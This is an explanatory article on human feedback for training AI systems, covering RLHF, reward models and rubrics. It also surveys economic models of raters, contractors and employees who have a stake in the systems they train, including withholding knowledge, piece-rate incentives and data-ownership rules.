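# Human feedback from people with a stake in the AI system they train

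## Who supplies human feedback, and what they stand to gain or lose

Human feedback is information people provide, knowingly or not, that a developer uses to train an AI system. It may be an example answer for the system to copy, a choice between two answers, a list of criteria for grading answers, or a recording of somebody at work. Developers rely on it because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as tact or knowing when to stop, is easy to recognise but hard to write as a rule.

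A feedback provider is anyone whose ratings, demonstrations, grading criteria or recorded work train a system. Many providers have a stake, meaning something to gain or lose, either through the pay for their feedback or through what the trained system later does. A lawyer who marks a model's legal drafts earns a fee and may one day lose clients to the model. Whether such stakes distort what AI systems learn depends partly on how the feedback enters training.

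### From a person's judgment to a trained model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that can do little except continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush's name, then moved on to executive orders and a convention on plant breeding. To fix this, developers train the model on example answers until it responds to questions in an orderly way. The people who write these examples are called demonstrators, a term that also covers people whose work a developer records.

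Raters judge or compare outputs. A rater typically sees two answers to the same question and marks which is better, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before using it. The preferred answer may still be wrong, because the rater only has to judge it better than the other one shown.

The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. The raters take no part in this step. Their judgments affect it only through the reward model's scores, which also reflect any slant in those judgments.

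The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the two answers' scores. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns the gap between the scores, r(A) − r(B), into this probability. Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters chose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85.

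This procedure does not separate an answer's quality from a rater's other reasons for choosing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the score stands for whatever aspects of the response the annotator was using. If raters prefer long answers, or answers that make lawyers look indispensable, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores.

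For harder tasks developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which answers to a task are scored. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic formula:

reward(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the task, y is the answer, and c₁ to c_K are the K criteria. Each s is the answer's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric has ten items, from strict ones (exactly five artefacts) to vague ones (language that stimulates curiosity).

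The person who writes a rubric may never see the answers scored with it. In one experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the only human judgment came from experts who had written an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts. An AI judge then scored a model's answers against those criteria, and the scores served as the reward in training. The judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The number of held-out answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81.

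Recorded work is the least visible way people supply feedback. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, illustrate this with an invented but realistic case. A customer-support worker rejects an AI assistant's draft and writes in an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs both versions and a quality team reviews them. The rejected draft and the correction form a preference pair, just as if a rater had compared them, although the worker was only doing the job. That pair can help tune an adapter, a small add-on to the model, which is then used in the next assistant.

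Language models, as well as people, now write many rubrics and make many comparisons. Lambert puts the cost of an AI judgment below one cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. Human data is still in demand for difficult cases, which tend to require experts, who often have a profession to protect.

### The people who do it

Crowd workers take small tasks on open platforms. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a task may last seconds on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and minutes to hours on Prolific. The platforms with the shortest tasks pay little, and the quality of the work is unreliable. Freelance sites such as Upwork offer whole projects and tend to get more careful work.

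Contractors work through specialised firms for longer stretches, and reporters and auditors have examined their working conditions in some detail. One such firm, Mercor, said it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). These contractors use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at jobs like writing a financial memo. Some work ten hours a week and others forty or more.

Many contractors are professionals whom the labs want for their training and judgment. Recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). According to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025), former investment bankers and students at the Juilliard music school have reportedly helped train OpenAI's models. Journalists also take this work. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*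 describes it as essentially the editorial work of judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

Employees may become feedback providers without applying for the role. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta wanted the data to build agents that carry out work tasks on their own, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Ordinary users also supply feedback, mostly unpaid. Lambert describes ChatGPT asking users to choose between two answers, and image generators such as Midjourney learning from which picture a customer picks. Some companies train on these choices directly, while others use them only to compare models.

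### Three stakes and three distortions

The simplest stake is pay for labeling. A rater paid this way may have no opinion about what the AI system should become. If the rater earns a fixed sum per comparison, reading less raises their hourly earnings, so they are likely to give careless, guessed or machine-written feedback. Santy and colleagues point out that participants on data platforms already use language models to finish tasks faster.

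Other people lose if the system succeeds, because it may take over their job or make their scarce skill common. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a firm that gave more than 5,000 support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of the most successful ones. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The firm and its new staff benefited, but it is less clear that the workers whose skill had set them apart did. Their natural response is to withhold knowledge or skill that the system could learn from. Ekelhart and colleagues argue that workers begin to withhold once they expect others to reuse their contributions against them, and that a worker whose whole job runs through the assistant may be unable to withhold without giving up the tool.

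Employees in the Meta programme could plainly see this stake. In an internal memo, the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, foresaw agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, as Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the recording. Their objections included the exposure of passwords and immigration papers, and some feared the data would help build their replacements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that staff across the company could access the recordings. It has not disclosed whether it trained any model on them. The episode is good evidence that employees had a motive to work differently while being recorded, but it provides no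 evidence that any of them did.

Some people who give feedback also gain if the system succeeds or behaves in a certain way. Axios found workers betting that training AI was the way to stay relevant. A rater may want a chatbot to share their politics, and a rater who is a doctor may want it to recommend seeing a doctor more often. People with such a stake may be tempted to steer the system, which means giving feedback that differs from their true judgment or usual behaviour in order to change what it learns. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowd workers follow their instructions or their own values. Following their own values is not quite steering, since their judgment may be sincere, but it can have the same effect on the reward model.

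The same stake can distort feedback in different ways. Someone who fears replacement could withhold help or steer the system by praising bad answers. A stake can also improve feedback, because someone who wants the system to work well has a reason to take more care than the pay would justify. One person can hold several stakes at once. A contractor with a background in news, who was earning money by training AI, joked to the *Wall Street Journal* that she was training it to take her job someday, a remark that Fortune repeated.

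### Why the kind of distortion matters

Suppose that 70% of honest judgments favour answer A over answer B, and that 30 of every 100 raters are unreliable. The 70 reliable raters give A 49 votes (70% of 70). If the other 30 guess, half of them choose A, bringing its total to 64. If they reverse their true judgment, only the 9 who prefer B vote for A, bringing its total to 58. If they always vote against A, it loses 49 to 51.

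| What the unreliable 30% do | Votes for A | Fitted score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Share of such raters at which A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly after all | 70% | 0.85 | – |
| Guess | 64% | 0.58 | never, while anyone is honest |
| Reverse their true judgment | 58% | 0.32 | above 50% |
| Always vote against A | 49% | −0.04 | above about 29% |

Guessing pulls A's share towards 50% but never past it, so a developer who collects enough comparisons will still find A ahead. To be equally sure of this, the developer needs a little over twice as many comparisons with 30% guessers, and about seven times as many with 30% reversers. The narrower gap also weakens the push towards A, because developers normally weigh the reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

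When raters share a bias, collecting more votes can make the wrong answer more certain. If the bias reduces the expected share of votes for A, the right answer, to 49%, A still wins by luck nearly four times in ten with 100 votes, but only about 2% of the time with 10,000. Fewer biased raters are needed to change the result on a closer question. Where honest opinion favors A by 55 to 45, a bloc of one rater in ten voting for B is enough to reverse the result.

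Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", whereas AI feedback is the opposite. This is reassuring only if raters make independent errors, and members of a profession who all fear the same product may not. Raters who put in little effort can also make the same errors. Hurried raters may all pick the longer answer, and raters who paste the task into the same chatbot all inherit its preferences. Either habit belongs in the bottom row of the table when the shared preference is for B, even though no one intended to influence the result.

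The arithmetic doesn't describe withholding well, because withholding mostly means leaving things out of the dataset. Collecting more data from the same people does not help if they all leave out the same technique.

### What a stake needs before it can do harm

People with a stake in a model may not act on that stake, and even if they do, their feedback may not change the model. To do harm, they need a motive strong enough to outweigh honesty, habit and the pay for good work, some influence on the result, and a low risk of detection. Detection matters because a contractor who loses the contract can distort little more feedback.

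Raters who guess save time whether or not their guesses affect the model, but raters who try to steer the system gain only if it changes, so their motive depends on pivotality, which is how much one person's feedback changes the trained system. One vote among thousands on the same kind of question changes very little. But if a prompt's rubric has seven or so equally weighted criteria, a single slanted one controls about 13% of the score for every answer to that prompt, and an AI judge will apply it as written throughout training. Experts who write criteria therefore have much more room to steer than crowd workers who compare answers.

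Dishonest feedback is hard to detect. In the 70% example, three in ten honest raters prefer B, so a dishonest vote for B looks like an ordinary minority opinion. A rater who went against the majority on every question would soon stand out, but one who did so only on the few questions that affected their interests would not. Detection is even harder after training. Ekelhart and colleagues note that once a contribution has gone into a model's weights, its effect on behaviour is difficult to estimate and harder to remove. People who withhold knowledge are the least likely to be caught, because a reviewer who lacks that knowledge cannot notice that it is missing.

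## Economic models of workers who train their replacement

Economists were studying withholding by workers long before AI existed. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the engineer Frederick Taylor described "soldiering", the habit among factory workers of working slowly on purpose so that their employer would not find out how fast they could do the job. He thought they had reason to do this, because many earned a fixed sum per piece, and an employer who saw somebody earning too much tended to cut the sum. A worker who made 10 pieces a day at $1 each, and then showed that 15 were possible, might soon be making 15 for the same $10.

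Later economists called this the ratchet effect. Good work today raises the standard the employer uses to set tomorrow's pay, so workers hold back. Robert Gibbons, in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* (1987), studied an employer who doesn't know how hard a job is and can't observe effort. He found that if neither side can make binding commitments about the future, no pay scheme of any kind will stop the worker from restricting output. This is because the employer can't promise to ignore what it learns, not because of piece rates themselves. Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod, in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (2000), studied the related case of workers who conceal improvements that threaten their jobs or pay. Something similar happened in Pakistani football factories, where cutters on piece rates spoke badly of a new tool that would have slowed them down.

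In the ordinary ratchet effect, an employer learns how much a worker can do but still needs the worker to do it. An employer that trains AI on recorded work also gets a system that can do part of the job and stays when the worker leaves.

### Bargaining with a firm that has kept the recordings

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models this situation with one firm, several workers and two periods. In the first period, the firm and each worker agree on a wage. The worker then decides how much knowledge, k, to put into recorded work, up to a maximum θ (the worker's skill), and output equals k. The wage cannot depend on k because the firm doesn't yet know what the worker knows, so it can't demand that knowledge in a contract. Hiding knowledge may take some effort, because the worker has to avoid documentation, move conversations off company channels or work in ways that are hard to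 record.

Between the two periods, the firm trains an AI on the records. The AI's quality, α(k), is what the firm could produce in that position without the skilled worker, either by automating the work or by giving the AI to a novice, and it rises with k. The firm and the worker then bargain again, because neither could commit earlier to second-period pay. The second period is the last, so the worker no longer has a reason to hide anything and produces θ.

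The bargaining rule gives each side what it would have without a deal, plus a share of whatever extra the deal creates. Without a deal the worker has nothing, while the firm still has α(k). If the worker's share of the extra is γ, the second-period wage is

w₂ = γ × (θ − α(k)),

or zero if the AI is better than the worker. Any knowledge that improves the AI lowers this wage.

In a simple two-period example, one worker can produce 10 in each period, the worker and the firm split evenly (γ = 0.5), and an AI can replace 80% of the knowledge shared. Without AI, each side gets 5 per period and 10 in total. If the firm records the work and the worker doesn't know why, the first period goes as before. In the second, the firm could produce 8 alone, so the worker adds only 2 and gets half of that. The worker ends with 6 and the firm with 14.

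The AI in this example never does any work, because the worker is still better at the job. The two sides' incomes still add up to 20. But the firm could now manage without the worker, and that alone moves 4 from the worker to the firm.

Suppose instead that the worker knows what the records are for, the firm expects the worker to act on it, and hiding costs nothing. The worker then hides everything, so first-period output and the wage are both zero and the AI learns nothing. In the second period the two sides split 10 as before, and each ends with 5. Cullen and colleagues prove more generally that if workers can withhold completely and at no cost, and each worker's knowledge improves an AI that never outperforms any of them, the firm and every worker end up strictly worse off than if the AI had been impossible.

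The firm would therefore gain by promising not to train on the records. In the example, the promise would be worth 5 to the firm if the worker believed it. But the worker would then share everything and, as in Gibbons's problem, the firm could raise its second-period income from 5 to 9 by breaking its word.

The severity of the collapse depends on the assumption that a worker who hides knowledge also produces less. Gans and Landry (2026) object in *Training Your Replacement* that the tactics workers most often name, such as talking off the record and writing thinner documentation, need not reduce output. If the worker can do the whole job and leave only an uninformative record, the firm loses only its AI. First-period output stays at 10, and both sides end with 10.

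Hiding knowledge usually costs the worker something, though. Each unit the worker shares raises the AI's quality by 0.8 and so lowers the worker's later wage by half of that, 0.4. If hiding a unit costs more than 0.4, the worker shares everything. This threshold is the worker's bargaining share (0.5) times the AI's gain from a unit of knowledge (0.8) times the weight of the second period relative to the first (1 here). If the second period represented five times as much work as the first, the threshold would be 2. Workers with a long career ahead and a strong bargaining position therefore have the most reason to withhold knowledge.

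An informed worker who shares the data may lose nothing overall. The data are worth 4 to the firm in the second period, sharing them costs the worker 4, and the firm has no other worker to get them from. Both sides know this when they bargain over the first-period wage, so under the model's bargaining rule the wage is 9 instead of 5.

| One worker, output 10 per period | First-period wage | Second-period wage | Worker's total | Firm's total |
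|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Worker shares unawares | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Hiding is free, and the firm expects it | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Worker is informed, but hiding costs more than 0.4 a unit | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Cullen and colleagues note that a worker whose data are crucial to the AI could end up better off, because the firm would use the AI in many other positions too. For this to happen, the worker has to know about being recorded in time to bargain, and has to be hard to replace as a source of data.

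### When colleagues can supply the same data

Few workers are that hard to replace. Cullen and colleagues assume that contributions are substitutes, so one person's knowledge adds less to the AI when others have already shared theirs. In the extreme case, the AI copies the best worker who shared. If the example had ten equally skilled workers and nine of them shared, the AI would reach a quality of 8 whatever the tenth did. The tenth worker's later wage would be 1 either way, so any cost of hiding, however small, would be a reason to share.

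No single worker is pivotal. Since none of them can change what the system learns by withholding data, none has a reason to withhold it. All ten share, and each ends with 6, the same as the unsuspecting worker, even if they are fully informed. The first-period premium also disappears, because the firm won't pay 9 to a worker whose data it can get from the other nine.

Hiding can also be a stable pattern. If the other nine workers are hiding their knowledge, the tenth worker's data alone would bring the AI to 8, and hiding is again worth 0.4 a unit. Whether a worker shares therefore depends on what they expect colleagues to do. In the model, as the others contribute more, each worker's best contribution rises or stays the same. A workplace could shift from hiding to sharing, or back, with no change in pay or technology.

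In an intermediate case, all ten workers' knowledge counts equally and adds up, and the AI reaches 8 only if everyone shares. Each unit that one worker hides raises that worker's later wage by 0.04 and the nine colleagues' wages by a total of 0.36. The worker therefore shares if hiding a unit costs more than 0.04, although hiding it would benefit the group at any cost up to 0.4.

When skills differ, the workers whose data firms most want become pivotal again. Suppose one worker, the star, has a skill of 10 and the other nine have a skill of 6, and the AI again reaches 80% of the best record. If the star shares everything, the AI's quality is 8 and the star's later wage is 1. If the star performs at 6 while being recorded, the AI's quality is 4.8 and the wage is 2.6. Hiding more would not lower the AI's quality further, because the colleagues' records already cover skill up to 6. So if hiding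 costs less than 0.4 a unit, the star hides exactly the four units that nobody else has.

The developer then gets plenty of data on ordinary work and almost none on what makes the best worker good. This gap would be hard to spot because the records would all be consistent with one another. Cullen and colleagues report that AI firms often ask for recordings of a client's top performers. By this reasoning, those workers have the strongest motive to hold something back and the best chance of making a difference by doing so.

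At the scale of a whole economy, almost no individual worker is pivotal. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models data as a by-product of production that builds up task by task and lets machines take over more of the work. Labour "trains its own replacement" by working, and nobody in the model can withhold data. Wages rise at first and then stagnate if the economy heads towards full automation, while the share of tasks that people still do shrinks ever more slowly. Leaving out withholding is a fair simplification if most useful data resemble the ordinary workers' records in the example above, but not if automating a task depends on a few experts.

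### Who should own the records

Cullen and colleagues use their model to compare a ban on recording, individual ownership of work data and collective ownership. The differences are easiest to see when workers are identical and the AI copies the best record, so the table uses that case, with three or more workers, a skill of 10 and an even split. It shows results first for an AI that reaches 80% of a worker's output, then for one that reaches 120%. Each cell gives the totals over both periods for a worker and for the firm, per position.

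| Rule | AI at 80%: worker / firm | AI at 120%: worker / firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on recording | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Firm owns the data, everyone shares | 6 / 14 | 5 / 17 |
| Each worker owns their own data | 6 / 14 | 5 / 17 |
| Workers own the data jointly | 10 / 10 | 11 / 11 |

A ban returns everyone to the world without AI. Workers have no reason to hide anything, but the extra output is lost when the AI would have been better than they are. In practice, AI could also still be trained despite a ban. The version that Cullen and colleagues described to survey participants would forbid employers to train AI on everyday work but would still let developers hire people specifically to produce training data. Contractors could then supply the data that employees no longer did.

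Under individual ownership, a worker who fails to reach a deal in the second period can withdraw both labour and data. That removes the motive to hide, since better data now mean at least as much pay. For a single worker, it also restores the full 10. But when nine colleagues have data just as good, withdrawing one worker's data costs the firm nothing, so that worker cannot charge for them. Each worker's decision to share also strengthens the firm's bargaining position against the others, an effect that no worker takes into account. Cullen and colleagues prove that individual ownership, the rule that participants in their survey liked best, leaves every worker strictly worse off than no AI at all when there are three or more identical workers whose data are perfect substitutes. This is true even if workers hold all the bargaining power.

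Perfect substitutability is a harsh assumption. In the model's additive case, where each of the ten workers contributes a tenth of an AI of quality 8, each worker receives a total of 8.2 under individual ownership, which is better than 6 but still below 10. The firm pays each worker a premium of 1.8 in the first period for data it can use against the other nine. Each worker then loses 3.6 in the second period because the other nine have sold their data.

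Under joint ownership, the workers bargain as one union and the firm has no workers and no data if talks fail, so no worker's contribution can weaken a colleague's bargaining position. The two sides divide everything the workers and the AI produce together, so both gain whenever the AI raises output. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the March 2026 version of the paper keeps this conclusion.

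The result depends heavily on the assumption that the firm is left with nothing. Real firms have old records, data from other sites and general-purpose models that somebody else trained. Suppose such a model could produce 5 in each position without help from these workers. With the 80% AI, joint ownership would then give each worker 2.5 in the second period and 7.5 in total. With the 120% AI, the total would be 8.5. A ban on using the workers' data would give them 7.5 in both cases. Joint ownership is therefore still at least as good for them as a ban, but it no longer protects them from AI. A union's veto over its members' records becomes less valuable as outside models improve.

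The veto must also work after the AI has been trained. In the model, workers who fail to reach a deal can then withdraw their data, but in practice removing one contribution from a trained AI is hard. A union that expected this difficulty could ask for the money early. In the 80% example, even a union with no data rights could hold out for a first-period wage of 9, as the lone worker did, if it bargained before the recording began.

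The members then have to agree on how to divide the proceeds. Cullen and colleagues suggest equal shares as one workable scheme but acknowledge that large differences in skill could cause friction. Suppose two workers have skills of 10 and 4, and an AI reaches 80% of the better one. Without AI, they would earn totals of 10 and 4. With joint ownership, the AI raises the weaker position's output to 8 in the second period, and the workers' half of total output comes to 16, or 8 each if split equally. The weaker worker's income doubles, while the stronger worker, whose knowledge produced the entire gain, loses 2. Both could be better off, but only if the weaker worker accepted a smaller share.

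The law is another obstacle, because US employers generally control the data that their employees generate. In an OECD survey that Cullen and colleagues cite, 90% of the US firms that collected such data said workers could not opt out. The closest thing to a precedent is the Screen Actors Guild's 2023 contract, which bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. This right to refuse falls short of joint ownership, but it gives the actors something to bargain with.

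All the rules also assume that workers lose something by hiding knowledge but not by working hard, so a flat wage is enough to get full output from them. If hard work did make them worse off, equal shares would give them little reason to do it. Ten workers who together received half the output would each keep only 0.05 of every extra unit produced.

### Why dismissal becomes a weak threat

Gans and Landry focus on how burdensome workers find effort. They start from Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's well-known 1984 model, in which a firm cannot watch its workers all the time and deters slacking by paying them more than they could get elsewhere. The worker rent is how much more a job is worth to a worker than their next best alternative. It has to be large enough that the fear of losing it outweighs the appeal of slacking.

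If the firm catches slackers at a rate λ a month, a slacker lasts 1/λ months on average. If effort costs the worker c a month, working is worthwhile when the rent R satisfies λR ≥ c, so the smallest sufficient rent is c/λ. For example, if effort costs $1,000 a month and the firm takes five months on average to catch a slacker, the rent must be at least $5,000. With a discount rate of 1% a month, a wage of $1,050 a month provides this rent.

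Now the firm installs an AI that learns from the worker's effort and finishes learning at a rate μ, which ends the job. A slacker teaches it nothing. Slacking therefore saves the effort and also postpones the worker's replacement, so the condition becomes λR ≥ c + μR, and the smallest rent rises to

R = c / (λ − μ).

If training takes ten months on average, the rent must be $10,000 and the wage $2,100, both double their previous values. Dismissal is now a weaker threat to a diligent worker, because working diligently also leads to losing the job.

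This leads Gans and Landry to their oddest conclusion, that a worker hired to train a replacement is better off than one in a world without AI, because the premium more than makes up for the shorter job. A firm may even create a position that pays more than the worker's output is worth, because the worker is also building an asset. But faster training requires a steeply higher rent. In the example, the rent is $30,000 when training takes six months on average, and it grows without limit as the average approaches five months, the time it takes to catch a slacker. When the rent is too high, the firm hires nobody, so the AI is never trained and the job disappears without being automated.

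The worker can also obstruct, which in this model means doing the job properly while withholding anything the AI could learn from, for example by leaving exceptions unlabelled or dealing with customers on unrecorded channels. The worker could lose the same job either by being caught obstructing or by cooperating until the AI is trained, so the worker cooperates only if the firm would catch obstruction at least as quickly as the AI would finish learning. Raising the wage doesn't help, because it makes the job more valuable to keep whether the worker obstructs or cooperates. A firm that takes 20 months to notice obstruction has to make the training last at least that long.

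Gans and Landry find that a payment on completion solves both problems. If the firm pays the worker $5,000 when the AI has learned the job, which is the rent the worker would have had without AI, the worker no longer loses by finishing the training and has no reason to obstruct it. The wage can go back to $1,050 and the firm can train as fast as the technology allows, but the worker no longer gains from AI. A smaller bonus allows somewhat faster training than a wage alone and generally leaves the worker some of the gain.

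The worker has to believe the firm will pay the bonus, but once the AI works, the firm gains by denying that this worker's cooperation completed it. The firm probably also decides when training counts as complete. Gans and Landry expect completion payments where outsiders can verify completion and the firm can credibly promise a large enough sum. Those conditions fit a narrow, testable task, such as processing one kind of claim, much better than a general office assistant that is never quite finished.

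The worker's advantage and the firm's difficulty both arise because this model has only one worker, whose slacking can delay the system. If a thousand people were training the same system, one slacker would hardly delay it, so the extra reason to slack would disappear and the required rent would fall back to $5,000. The firm would still have to pay $1,550 a month because the job would not last, but the worker would no longer gain from being replaced, and no one would have a private reason to obstruct the training.

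The timing of pay also matters. Gans and Landry open with Meta's recording programme, which began while the company was cutting about 10% of its workforce, but their model sets pay at hiring, when both sides know about the AI. Existing staff agreed to their pay before the programme began. If an employer kept the old wage of $1,050 and began training an AI that would take ten months on average to finish, cooperating would be worth about $455 to the worker, and slacking until caught would be worth about $5,000. An employer who announces such a programme without offering anything in return therefore gives existing staff a reason to slack.

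The model by Gans and Landry and the one by Cullen and colleagues describe different periods, so they need not conflict, even though pay rises in one and falls in the other. A firm might pay workers more while the AI is learning, so that they teach it honestly, and pay those who remain less afterwards.

### Workers who train an AI copy of themselves

Some workers choose to train an AI on their own style or methods because it helps them. A copywriter, for instance, might feed in old campaigns to get better first drafts. In *Incentives for Digital Twins*, Wu and Sundararajan (2025) ask how much such a worker would train this "AI twin". In their model, the worker first chooses how much to train it, by giving examples or rating its output, and the manager sees the result before offering a contract. The model assumes that training costs nothing and can only improve the work, so more training is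 always better for society. A worker who stops short of the maximum therefore does so for strategic reasons.

The manager can see whether a job turned out well but not how hard the worker tried. Let p₀ be the chance of a good outcome when the twin does the work with no real effort from the worker, p₁ the chance when the worker makes an effort, and c the cost of that effort. To make effort worthwhile, the manager has to pay a bonus of c/(p₁ − p₀) for a good outcome. The worker sometimes collects it on the strength of p₀ alone, and so ends up with an average surplus of

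U = p₀ × c / (p₁ − p₀).

The table applies this formula to some invented figures.

| Effect of training | p₀ | p₁ | c | Bonus | Worker's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 80% | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Mainly a better twin on its own | 50% | 85% | 10 | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Mainly better joint work | 35% | 95% | 10 | 16.7 | 5.8 |
| Only easier work | 30% | 80% | 6 | 12 | 3.6 |

The worker benefits most from a twin that improves most when working alone, though one might expect the opposite of somebody afraid of replacement. When the twin often succeeds unaided, a good outcome is weak evidence of the worker's effort, so the manager has to offer a larger bonus to get any effort. A twin that makes the worker more effective, or the work less tiring, lowers the worker's pay. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that a strategic worker trains the twin only where its solo performance improves faster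 than its performance with the worker.

This also has a limit, because at some point the manager is better off with the twin alone. In the example, before training, the worker's effort is worth paying for if the manager values a good outcome at least 32 more than a bad one. After the training in the table's second row, the difference has to be more than 69. A worker on high-stakes tasks can therefore train such a twin safely, but a worker on routine tasks has to stop earlier to keep the job.

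Wu and Sundararajan link these results to types of work. Workers have the best incentive to train the twin where a non-expert can easily check its output but a person cannot easily improve it by editing, as in their examples of software maintenance and art. Where editing is easy, as in customer service and much writing, the twin mostly saves effort, and the worker has reason to leave it only partly trained. They suggest that a share in the intellectual property might restore the incentive, but this, like a completion bonus, would require working out how much each person had contributed.

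All of this assumes that workers look ahead. In a two-period version of the model, Wu and Sundararajan find that workers who think only of the present may train the twin too much and lose their jobs to it. The risk is greatest where training brings the largest immediate productivity gains. Wu and Sundararajan expect workers to change their behaviour once they understand this risk. If so, the records that firms collected before then would be fuller than any they collect afterwards.

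## Economic models of raters paid per label

A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison and has no other stake in the system has a reason to hurry. Suppose that reading two answers properly takes 30 seconds longer than clicking on one at random, and that the rater values an hour at $12. If the buyer pays the same for every label, the rater saves time worth $0.10 on each label by guessing. A higher price per label doesn't remove this incentive, because guesses earn the higher price too.

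Hiring raters creates what economists call a principal–agent problem. The principal (the company buying labels) wants something that depends on the effort of the agent (the rater), but can't observe that effort. The usual solution is to pay for something observable that increases with effort. The number of labels is easy to observe, but raters can produce the most labels by not reading what they are labeling.

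### Paying for what is easy to count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In the model, workers shift their attention to wherever extra attention earns the most. If only one part of the job pays extra, they neglect the other, even if they don't dislike doing it.

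In labelling, the two parts are the number of labels and the care taken over each. Leaving risk aside, the best piece rate in the model is

piece rate = value of one more label − value of the care it crowds out.

If one more label is worth $0.30 to the buyer, but rushing to produce it loses $0.20 worth of care, the buyer should pay $0.10 per label. If the lost care is worth $0.30 or more, the buyer should pay nothing per label.

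Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for jobs in which the unmeasured part is essential and attention to one part comes at the expense of the other. For these jobs, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing a remodel on time. The result assumes that people will do some work willingly and divide it as the employer asks. That is plausible for a contractor with a supervisor and regular hours, but less so for an anonymous crowd worker, who could collect an hourly wage and do almost nothing.

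Their theory also suggests splitting the work, so that one person does the easily measured parts for performance pay and another does the rest. A labelling firm could pay by the piece for comparisons with a clear right answer and by the hour for contested ones. The firm could also make neglect less rewarding, for instance by keeping every comparison on the screen for 45 seconds so that raters who guess save attention but don't finish sooner.

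### Gold questions

A buyer who wants to keep piece rates has to measure how carefully raters work. Buyers commonly mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, and pay a bonus for each one a rater answers correctly.

Suppose that care raises a rater's chance of being right from 50% to 90%, and that 5% of the labels are gold questions the rater can't recognise. Care over one label then raises the expected number of bonuses by 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.02. Since care costs $0.10, it pays only if the bonus is more than $5. In general, the bonus b must satisfy

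b > c / (q × (p₁ − p₀)),

where c is the cost of care per label, q is the share of labels the buyer checks, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a right answer with and without care.

| Share of labels checked | Bonus at which care breaks even | Careful rater's average bonus total, 1,000 labels | Typical swing either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $25.00 | $225 | $24 |
| 5% | $5.00 | $225 | $11 |
| 10% | $2.50 | $225 | $8 |
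| 20% | $1.25 | $225 | $5 |

Checking more labels lowers the bonus in proportion but leaves the total paid in bonuses unchanged. Of the $225, only $100 compensates the rater for the effort of being careful. A rater who guessed would collect the other $125 by luck, so the careful rater keeps it as a surplus, like the worker with a digital twin in Wu and Sundararajan's model. The buyer can recover this surplus by cutting the base pay, if the base pay is at least $0.125 a label.

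More checking makes a rater's income steadier, which matters to raters who dislike risk. But for every gold question, the buyer uses an expert's time to settle the answer and a rater's time to produce an unneeded label.

### When careful people disagree

The gold-question example assumes that a right answer exists. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that preference labels usually have no right answer, because careful people can prefer different answers. The buyer can't judge raters by the finished model's performance either, because that signal is late and noisy, and developers train the model on labels from many people and from AI systems.

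In the model, a rater labels some share of the items carefully and guesses the rest at random. An expert then relabels a sample, and the buyer counts how often the two agree. Suppose that 70% of careful people prefer answer A, and that the expert is as likely to prefer it as any other careful person. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a guesser 50% of the time. Because care now raises agreement by only 8 percentage points, the bonus in the 5% example has to rise from $5 to $25. With a 60–40 split, it would have to be $100.

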